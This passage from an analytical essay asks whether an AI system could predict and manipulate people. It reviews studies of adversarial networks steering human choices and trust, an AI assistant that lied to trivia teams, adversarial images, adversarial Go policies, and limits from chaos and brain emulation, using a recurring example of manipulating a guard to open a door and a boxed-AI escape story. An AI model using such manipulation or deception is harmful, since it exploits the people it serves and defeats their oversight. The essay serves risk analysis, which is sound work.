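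If architecture matters most, the brain-like networks should predict people better regardless of their initial training data, and should stay ahead after ten million choices. If familiarity matters most, the networks trained on human writing should lead at first, regardless of architecture, and the others should gradually catch up. On the capability view, larger networks should also close both gaps. The researchers would have to check that the networks not trained on human writing weren't simply worse at everything, perhaps by having all the networks predict a computer-controlled player as well.

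Binz and colleagues have proposed part of this, which is to train networks of different designs from scratch on Psych-101. A cheaper version would replace the people with artificial agents. Researchers could train agents with different architectures in the same simulated world, or agents with the same architecture in different worlds, and have each predict the others after the same number of observations. This would also test the claim about *any* less capable mind, which experiments on people can't do.

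## Whether a mind can be steered without being understood

A machine that predicted people badly might still be able to manipulate them. The dog owner with the biscuits tried things and kept what worked, without having to learn what went on in the dog's head. If that method works well enough on people, a manipulator may not need to resemble them or be more capable than they are.

### Trial and error

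An online shop's email program can steer customers without understanding them. It sends ten subject lines to 1,000 customers each, counts the purchases, sends the most successful line to everyone else, and tries ten variations on it the following week. It contains nothing about why one line sold more than another. The same procedure could find which coloured light makes pigeons peck most often. So the program doesn't need an architecture like its target's, and it is far less intelligent than a customer or a pigeon.

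Trial and error needs many attempts, a response the manipulator can observe, failures that do the manipulator little harm, and a target that stays much the same from one attempt to the next. The shop has all of these, but someone who wants a particular guard to open a door has almost none of them. Suppose one message in 1,000 would work on the guard, and he reports the sender after the third failure. A sender who picks messages at random has about a 0.3% chance of success (1 − 0.999³). If the sender instead uses a model of the guard to discard most of the bad messages before sending any, so that one in ten of those left would work, the chance rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

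Such a model only has to respond roughly as the guard would, without explaining anything about him, and a machine can learn one from records of behaviour.

### A network trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could imitate their choices. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation. The adversary received a reward whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted, and it improved by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. While a person played, the imitation network processed the person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of that person's experience so far.

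The adversary could in principle have trained on people directly, but that would have taken far too many games. The network that imitated people in the first game needed records from only 484 players. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the networks that imitated people had between 3 and 10 units, far too few to represent anything like a theory of human motivation.

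In the first game, a person chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its task was to get the person to choose one square, the target, more often than the other, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time.

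The adversary achieved this through timing. In simulations, it tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Suppose someone is 90% likely to choose the target on 60 of the turns and only 50% likely on the other 40. If the adversary puts all 50 rewards on those 60 turns, the player will on average find 22.5 rewards in 74 choices of the target, and 2.5 in 26 choices of the other square. The target seems to give a reward about 30% of the time and the other square about 10%, so the player has a good reason to prefer the target.

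The adversary also found more specific tricks. After an opening run of rewards on the target square, it rewarded that square only now and then, which saved rewards for later while keeping the player on the target. When a player tried the other square, it briefly gave more rewards on the target to bring them back. One simulated player tended to try the other square once, find no reward and return. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after each of these visits, so the player missed it.

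The second game tested attention. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. This adversary had no access to people's responses and could only change the order of the 350 symbols. It put more of the rare ones towards the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

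In each of the ten rounds of the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as it could. It paid back generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. They trained another adversary to equalize the two players' total earnings, and it significantly reduced the gap between them. If a person invested 10 units, for instance, the adversary received 30 and paid back about 10, leaving each with 20.

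The adversary learned to win trust before cheating, as human swindlers do, because this earned more against the model imitating people. Nothing in its design represented trust. This is strong evidence that, at least in a small game, steering people doesn't require a theory of them.

The games were small. Players received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiling face or unit earned. They had no reason to care which square they chose, and in the first game they learned about the squares only through rewards that the adversary controlled. A guard, by contrast, has strong reasons to keep the door shut and can check a suspicious request with a colleague. The adversary's control was also far from complete. If people would otherwise have chosen each square half the time, the adversary changed about 20 choices in 100.

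The manipulation didn't work equally well on everyone. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analyses the same two kinds of task, choosing between two options and withholding a response. Its abstract classifies 36% of people as resistant and reports that behaviour before the manipulation predicts how susceptible someone will be, with a correlation of −0.60. That would help a manipulator who can choose whom to target, but it would be less useful to one who needs a particular person, such as a guard, who turns out to be resistant.

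### How good the model has to be

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a simple program that learns from rewards by a rule similar to the Rescorla–Wagner formula. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often simulated players chose the target square.

| | Imitation of people | Imitation of the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary trained on people's choices** | 76.4% | 55.2% |
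| **Adversary trained on the program's choices** | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary lost most of its effectiveness against the other kind of player, even in a game with only two buttons. This is a problem for the claim that a capable system could manipulate *any* less capable mind. But resemblance between adversary and player doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the two adversaries had the same basic design and each did well against the kind of player it had practised on.

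A much simpler method can work about as well on people. The game with the two squares comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which announced a competition to find out whether psychological rules of thumb or quantitative models were better at influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem entered a short rule, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), based on their hunch that people like regularity. At first every second click on the target square brought a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern paused until they came back. The other square's rewards appeared only when the player seemed committed to the target, or at the end.

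Under this rule, players chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% for Dezfouli and colleagues' network. The two experiments had different players, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rule that does little more than count clicks apparently did about as well as a network trained against simulated people.

The rule contained no model of the player, but the people who wrote it had a fairly loose idea about human minds. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say whether players liked the pattern because it made rewards predictable, because it gave them a feeling of control, or for some other reason. Evidently a manipulator can exploit a tendency without knowing what causes it.

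The rule also led people to act slightly against their own interest. Among its players, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6. This technically meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition for impressive persuasion, but the difference was worth only 3.4 cents.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task, so the competition doesn't show that rules of thumb are generally better than models. The paper apparently covers the part of the competition in which entrants had to fix all the rewards in advance, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' winning rule reacted to each choice. If so, a good model may matter more when the manipulator can't see how the target responds, because feedback can correct a crude rule's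 errors along the way.

### An assistant that lied

The games with squares and symbols involved one person at a time and no conversation. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to ordinary work, in which an AI assistant gave a team bad advice. They also compared an attacker that relied on a psychological theory with one that relied on a learned model.

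Teams of three university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the students answered a question separately, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last 15, it tried to reduce the team's score, and nobody had told the students it would.

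Each round, the AI attacker had to decide whether to lie. A successful lie made the team lose points, but the game then revealed the right answer, so the students would trust the AI less in the next round. When the AI lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate member so far, if that answer was wrong. To plan a series of lies, it had to predict how the students' trust would change.

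The theory-based attacker used a formula in which trust rises with each success and falls with each failure. Before an adjustment for the other team members, average trust is

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f),

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and w_s and w_f are the weights people give them. If both weights are 1, an AI with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust of 8/12, or 67%. One exposed lie reduces it to 8/13, or 62%. The other attacker replaced the formula with a small neural network, which predicted how the students would divide their points from the round number, who was right and how well everyone had done in the last five rounds.

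The 13 teams that faced the learned-model attacker scored significantly worse than before the attack, and significantly worse than the 12 teams that faced the theory-based attacker. The theory-based attacker also seemed to hurt performance somewhat, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.12).

The experiment shows only that a learned model can beat a bad theory, not that a manipulator is better off without a theory. The theory predicted the division of points less accurately than the assumption that everyone would get an equal share. The two attackers also differed in other ways. The theory-based attacker planned to the end of the game and tried to maximise the difference between the team's score with and without the AI, while the learned-model attacker looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score. No team faced an AI that lied at random, so the experiment also doesn't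 show how much of the damage depended on having a model at all.

The students learned to distrust the AI, but Musaffar and colleagues think they did so too late to prevent the harm. They also think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it depends on quick feedback about who was right. Any method of steering by feedback has this weakness. An AI that gave a company bad advice about a ten-year investment might wait years to find out whether the advice had worked.

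The same attack worked on language models. Musaffar and colleagues gave several models the records of the games, including the students' conversations, and asked them to divide the points. All scored significantly worse during the attack. Those trained to reason step by step lost the most, partly because they had been doing best before it. This seems to conflict with Dezfouli and colleagues' finding that tricks don't transfer between different kinds of learner. But any learner that judges advisers by their record may be vulnerable to one who is reliable at first and then lies. The models may also have picked up misplaced trust from the students' conversations.

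### Images altered to fool a network

Machines can sometimes influence people through inputs designed for other machines. An image-recognition network assigns a probability to each label, such as "cat" or "dog", and a researcher can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter those probabilities. By making many small changes that raise the probability of "cat", she can get the network to label a dog as a cat with high confidence, while a person still sees a dog. The altered image is called an "adversarial example", and it often fools other networks too, including ones the researcher has never had access to.

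Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to mislead neural networks could also mislead people. They designed the alterations to mislead ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Each of 38 people saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a flickering pattern, and had to choose between two labels. As a control, the researchers turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them, which made the picture equally noisy but no longer misleading to a network. The alterations influenced people's choices.

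Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The misleading alterations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. These alterations were fairly large, so they may have partly hidden details people needed.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller alterations and no time limit. People saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different label, and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even when the picture showed an omelette and the question made little sense, people tended to choose the version that a network would score as more cat-like. When the researchers asked about the other label instead, people's answers to the same pair shifted towards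 the other version. This makes it unlikely that they were just picking the sharper picture.

The effect on people was small. When each pixel could change by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people agreed with the alteration 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that wasn't used to create the images agreed 85.3% of the time. Even with larger alterations, people made few mistakes when asked what a picture showed. Across millions of viewers, a shift of two percentage points would mean some influence over some people, but that is very far from making anyone see something that isn't there.

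These experiments also offer a limited test of the similarity view. Veerabadran and colleagues altered images with two kinds of network, a convolutional one, whose design was inspired by the primate visual system, and one that used self-attention, a design originally developed for language. People chose the version altered by the convolutional network 51.5% of the time and the one altered by the self-attention network 52.5% of the time, a difference that could be chance. When the two competed directly, people clearly preferred the self-attention network's images. If resemblance to the brain were what mattered, the convolutional network should have influenced people more. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images. The networks resembled people mostly in the kinds of images they had been exposed to, which fits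 the earlier evidence that familiarity can matter more than architecture.

Some psychologists doubt that people and networks share much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed a study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people strange patterns that networks confidently label as ordinary objects. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But a participant choosing among 48 labels could count as agreeing by matching the network on just two images. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on most of them.

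Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making sensible guesses from colours and shapes. For example, a network classified a pattern with a bright orange curve as a volcano. If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suits an orange curve. So for ten images, they chose alternatives that shared the obvious features, such as "lighter" and "table lamp" for the orange curve. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

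This criticism concerns a different kind of image from those in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, and is mainly about whether networks see as people do. A manipulator wouldn't care whether a picture influenced people through deep similarities between networks and people or through a faint orange curve. But the criticism shows how easily a forced choice can exaggerate an influence. Someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat has to pick one, though outside the experiment he would have called both omelettes.

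### From brain responses to behaviour

A manipulator that could measure the brain would have another source of feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. The alterations shifted the judgements of both monkeys and people as predicted, but they were easy to see.

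Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They recorded the brain activity of a few people reading sentences, and used a language model's internal activity to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond. They then searched a large collection of text for sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses. When new people read these sentences, their responses were stronger or weaker as predicted. The sentences that produced strong responses tended to be rather unusual.

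The researchers used a system built nothing like a brain to gain a striking degree of control over one. But they controlled how active certain areas were, which is a long way from controlling what someone believes or does. An odd sentence about a bank can strongly activate a reader's language areas without making the reader any more likely to reveal a password.

### When the weaker party does the steering

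Animals can manipulate others that are at least as clever as they are. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the chick pushes out the warbler's own eggs. The warblers then feed the chick until it is several times their size, partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks. The chick has never met a warbler before and doesn't know why the call works. Some parasites without brains also manipulate their hosts. One group of fungi infects ants and makes them climb a plant and bite into it before they die, which leaves the fungus in a good place to spread its spores.

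The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued in 1984 that many animal signals evolved as manipulation. Animals benefit from predicting what others will do, which Krebs and Dawkins called "mind-reading". A dog usually bares its teeth before it bites, so other dogs benefit from backing away when they see the teeth. But once they do, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without biting. The victim is open to manipulation because it reads others well. An ant would be immune because it ignores a dog's teeth. This suggests that a more sophisticated mind may give a manipulator more to exploit, which fits MIRI's point that people are easier to persuade than cats.

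In Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, a weak program can beat one that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary learned to win nearly every game by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and human amateurs could beat it. A strong amateur on the research team learned the trick and used it to defeat top programs without a computer's help.

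The adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which was a great advantage. The result shows that a weaker player with a copy of a stronger one to practise on can find weaknesses that the stronger player hasn't detected. It doesn't show that steering can work without a model, because the adversary had something close to an emulation of its victim.

These cases show that greater capability isn't necessary for manipulation, though they don't refute the claim that enough of it is sufficient. The manipulator doesn't have to work out a method itself, because trial and error can find one. Natural selection tested countless variations on cuckoos and fungi, and most of the failures died without offspring. The Go adversary played a huge number of games in training. A cuckoo chick inherits what worked, much as a human player can learn the trick against KataGo from someone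 else.

But a manipulator that depends on past trials can do only what those trials prepared it for. The cuckoo chick can get warblers to feed it, but not to build a second nest. If the warblers start to throw out unfamiliar eggs, cuckoos need many generations to evolve better copies. A highly capable agent might work out a new approach within minutes of a single failure. Capability therefore helps a manipulator most when the target is unfamiliar and it can't risk many failures, as with the guard. A much less capable system could be an effective manipulator if it can try many times and loses little by failing, like an AI service that talks to millions of people a day.

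## How far a less capable mind can be predicted or emulated

A manipulator that can't risk many failures has to predict accurately how its target will respond. Greater intelligence can improve its predictions, but it can't supply facts about the target that nobody has measured. In some systems, even tiny gaps in those facts soon ruin a prediction.

### Small errors that grow

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this point to the human brain. They rely on chaos theory, which studies systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Detailed forecasts are useful for about ten days, and after that they do worse than the historical averages for the same place. The argument runs as follows:

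1. Nobody can measure the state of a system perfectly.
2. In a chaotic system, the error in the measurement grows exponentially, so detailed forecasts become useless after a limited time, however intelligent the forecaster.
3. Some of what the brain does is probably chaotic.
4. So even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict some of what people do, which would make people harder to manipulate.

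*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* gives the standard estimate of how long a forecast stays reliable:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The logarithm is what makes long forecasts so hard.

Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball bounces off a disk, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If a player knows the starting position to within 0.1 mm and can accept an error of 2.5 cm, her forecast lasts for ln(250)/1.6, or about 3.4 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/1.6, which is 6.9/1.6, or about 4.3 bounces. A further thousandfold improvement reduces her starting error to the width of an atom and adds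 another 4.3 bounces, for a total of about 12. In any chaotic system, a thousandfold better measurement lengthens the forecast by only about 6.9/λ.

More computing power doesn't remove the problem either. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence's argument that uncertainty dominates beyond a certain time, and further computation stops helping.

*Predictability* calls the formula too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average and errors grow faster at some times than at others. A particular forecast may therefore last longer or fail sooner than the formula implies.

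How much of this applies to people is unclear. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which single neurons from several animals fired chaotically. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so measuring that activity a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or three to five seconds. But researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

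A person can behave predictably even if their neurons fire chaotically. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but when a rabbit meets a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell. An adult asked for 7 × 8 will probably say "56", whatever their neurons were doing a second earlier. Averages can also be predictable when details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, but warn that the statistics may themselves change unpredictably.

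Chaos therefore rules out some plans but not others. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a boxed AI says something that makes a person speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they see, starting a chain of events that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because a small error somewhere along it would grow too large. Chaos is much less of an obstacle to getting an employee to open an attachment that looks like the ones he opens every morning.

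AI Impacts also suggests that empathy may predict people better than a detailed model with a different structure, because human brains are alike. That would favour the similarity view, but chaos is a poor reason to believe it. A guard's twin sister can't track tiny errors growing inside his brain either. If she predicts him well, she must be relying on his fairly stable habits and preferences, which an outsider could learn too.

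### Steering without a long forecast

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically. But vibrating it fast enough forces it to stand upright, which makes its position predictable.

The reply adds that the chaos argument proves too much, because humans also live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans. That is a good answer to the view that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from being dangerous, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that some abilities have a ceiling. AI Impacts itself doubts that humans helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

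Frequent correction can make a long forecast unnecessary. Suppose a manipulator has a plan for her target, and any departure from it doubles every day. Without correction, the departure grows about a thousandfold in ten days and a billionfold in thirty. If she can observe the target each evening and undo half of the departure, it never grows, and she only has to predict one day ahead. Con artists don't need to script a month of conversation, because they can read each reply before they write the next message.

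According to AI Impacts, a controller must act faster than the errors grow and be able to affect whatever is causing them. Completely controlling a brain would take more than one input per second, including microscopic inputs at precise places inside it, which would be impossible by email. But a manipulator rarely needs complete control. Someone who wants a guard to open a door only needs to influence that decision, not the rest of his thoughts, and the guard's own habits and goals keep much of his behaviour stable between messages.

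She needs to stay in contact with the guard. If he spends two weeks at his sister's house without his phone, he may mention his new online friend and hear that the friend sounds like a fraud. Someone who talks to the same AI system every day has less of this protection.

### Defying a prediction

A guard who suspects that someone is predicting him may try to prove the prediction wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that in some situations nobody could predict such a person, even in principle. He called a person "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor matters more to them than which option they get. Suppose a guard can start his patrol at the north or the south entrance. North is worth 7 to him and south 3, but surprising the predictor is worth an extra 10. If she predicts north, he would rather start at the south entrance, which is then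 worth 13 to him, than at the north entrance, which is worth only 7.

Scriven's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the guard will start at the north entrance.
2. The guard has the same information and enough time to work out what it implies, so he knows that she predicts north.
3. He would rather surprise her, so he starts at the south entrance.
4. The prediction is therefore false. The same reasoning applies if she predicts south, so her information can't imply a true prediction.

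Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help her, because the guard works it out for himself. She can't fix the problem by reversing her prediction either, because he will work out whatever she settles on.

This reasoning doesn't require free will, or even a mind. *Self Prediction*, an encyclopedia entry on a similar argument, notes that a simple machine could defy predictions too. For example, an engineer could build a lamp that reads a prediction from a card and lights up only if the prediction is "dark". Any prediction the lamp reads will be wrong, but one it doesn't read can easily be right. Likewise, the guard's defence depends on his learning the prediction in step 2.

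In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson objected to this step. Scriven needs both people to finish their calculations, but the amount each must do depends on how much the other does. Suppose the predictor has to follow all of the guard's reasoning and then take one more step to reach her conclusion, while the guard has to follow all of hers and then take one more step to defy it. If she can do p steps and he can do g, she finishes only if p is at least g + 1, and he finishes only if g is at least p + 1, so they can't both finish. If she can do 1,000 steps and he can do 100, only she finishes, and her prediction succeeds.

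The argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the person being predicted can finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. Without it, for any given predictor there is a possible person who could defy it, and for any given person there is a possible predictor who could predict them, but it doesn't follow that there could be a person whom nobody could predict. The argument still fails if the guard can calculate for as long as he likes, because a predictor could do so too, and neither would ever finish unless the premise is true.

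A large gap in capability makes Scriven's defence nearly useless to the weaker party. A human guard couldn't reproduce a superintelligence's calculation before he had to act, and he probably wouldn't know what information it had. Scriven allows that someone can predict a contrapredictive person if that person is wrong about what the predictor knows. The defence works best between near equals, such as two poker players who have studied each other for years.

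The guard may still learn of a prediction if the predictor acts on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully. Similarly, a stranger who offers the guard a large bribe reveals that she thinks he might accept it.

### Matching pennies

The guard could also stop trying to outguess the predictor and choose at random, as Scriven recommends when someone can't work out the prediction. The game of matching pennies shows why this works. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

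Suppose a person chooses by tossing a fair coin, and a machine tries to match her. If the machine chooses heads with probability q, its chance of winning is

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2.

The q cancels out, so the machine's strategy makes no difference. A superintelligence that knew everything about her up to the moment of the toss would still win only half the time on average. But if she chose heads 60% of the time, a machine could win 60% of its games by always choosing heads.

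*Mind Reader*, a student project by Satat, pitted a program that combined 26 prediction methods against a computer making random choices, in a race to 500 points. The game lasted 997 of a possible 999 turns, and the program guessed wrong half the time.

People are bad at being random. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two engineers at Bell Labs, built machines from electrical relays to exploit this. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. That is a small advantage, but someone guessing at random would have less than one chance in a billion of doing so well.

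Shannon's machine was simpler. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his description of it. The machine tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether she had changed her choice between them, which gives eight possible situations. If she had reacted the same way the last two times she was in a situation, the machine predicted that she would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. Suppose she loses with heads, switches to tails and loses again. If she switched the last two times she had lost, switched and lost again, the machine predicts heads.

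To do this, Shannon's machine only had to store two reactions for each of eight situations, or 16 bits in all. It "beat all comers", according to a review in the South China Morning Post of a book by William Poundstone. It also beat Hagelbarger's machine by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and got an average score of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. Their own program, which looked for longer patterns, then beat Shannon's by 57.3 to 42.7. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) described an AI for the same game that keeps revising its model of how its human opponent makes decisions.

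A machine with 16 bits of memory is far less capable than a person and nothing like one, yet it predicted people better than chance. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* recounts Shannon's joke that it played more like Edgar Allan Poe than like John von Neumann. In von Neumann's game theory, players should randomise. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins the game by copying his opponent's facial expression and noticing what thoughts come to him. The boy uses his own mind as a stand-in for his opponent's, much as the simulation account describes, whereas Shannon's machine did well just by counting.

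Randomness offers less protection against manipulation than against prediction. A guard can toss a coin to decide which entrance to patrol first, because either will do. But if he tosses a coin to decide whether to let strangers in, he will let in about half of them. A fixed rule, such as never opening the door without a second signature, would work much better. The rule makes him completely predictable, but a manipulator who knows he will refuse her still has to forge the signature or persuade him to break the rule, and her prediction doesn't tell her how to do either.

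### What a good regulator needs

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can control a system without understanding it. If it did mean that, it would count against the idea that a machine can steer people without understanding them.

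However, "model" here means only that the regulator's response depends on the system's state in a fixed way. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it meets this condition. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, and they prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Roughly, if a regulator responded to one state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome steadier by always using one of them. If both led to the same outcome, using only one would be simpler and work equally well.

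The fixed rule can also give the same response to many states. If one response is best in every state, a device that always gives that response counts as a model of the system, even if it can't detect anything. The theorem doesn't cover how a regulator could learn its rule, and it doesn't apply to regulators that are merely good enough. So it is compatible with the earlier experiment in which a rule that did little more than count clicks steered people's choices.

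### Predicting the course of a life

Matching pennies tests predictions a few seconds ahead. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict people's lives six years ahead. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families from the birth of a child and recorded nearly 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. The contest asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

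Salganik and colleagues scored the teams by R², the proportion by which predictions reduce squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average, since 1 − √0.8 is about 0.11. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

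This fits the limits view fairly well, because sophisticated methods gained so little over simple ones. But the teams had about six times as many variables as families to learn from, which makes it hard to tell real patterns from accidental ones. The surveys also left out a lot. If a boy's grades fell because his best friend moved away when he was 14, no one could have predicted that from data collected by the age of nine. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

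A manipulator usually has an easier task than the teams did. She needs to predict how someone will respond to a message this afternoon, and she learns more from every reply. The contest is therefore better evidence against schemes that depend on predicting a particular person's life six years ahead than against this kind of short-term manipulation.

### Copying a brain

A manipulator with a sufficiently detailed copy of someone's brain could test messages on it without any theory of how people think. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy possible would stop matching it within about a second.

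The copy might still be useful. She could run it 1,000 times with tiny differences at the start, and if it opened the door in 700 runs, she could estimate the guard's chance of opening it at about 70%. She wouldn't need to know what he would be thinking at any particular moment. The method would fail only if the small differences made the proportion unreliable, which AI Impacts thinks is possible.

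Nobody knows how detailed such a copy would have to be. An emulation could treat neurons as fairly simple units if the random details inside each one average out, but otherwise it might have to include individual proteins or molecules. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power required, which range from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second for simple neurons up to 10^43 for the random motion of molecules. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 could do a little under 2 × 10^18, which is fast enough for the lowest estimates but far too slow for the highest.

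Researchers have yet to emulate even very small brains convincingly. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm, partly for lack of funding. That same year, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, partly because neurons also send chemical signals to others that they aren't wired to. In 2024, a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, a simulation of 136 of the neurons inside a virtual body. It moved towards food in a zigzag like a real worm's, but this was only one kind of worm behaviour.

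Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In 2024, a large collaboration published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. They used it to predict which neurons would respond to the taste of sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts, and most of the predictions they tested were correct. So researchers can learn a good deal about some reflexes from a wiring map, even when the simulation leaves out hormones, learning and most of the differences between neurons. In 2025, researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons.

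Mammals are much harder. Also in 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The images for a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

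A superintelligence could probably design better microscopes and faster software, but it would still need a brain to measure. The methods behind these maps destroy preserved tissue by cutting it into slices far thinner than a hair, so they couldn't be used on a guard whom the superintelligence needs alive to open a door. A static map also leaves out much of the chemical state that affects how a living brain responds, so the superintelligence would need recordings from the living brain as well.

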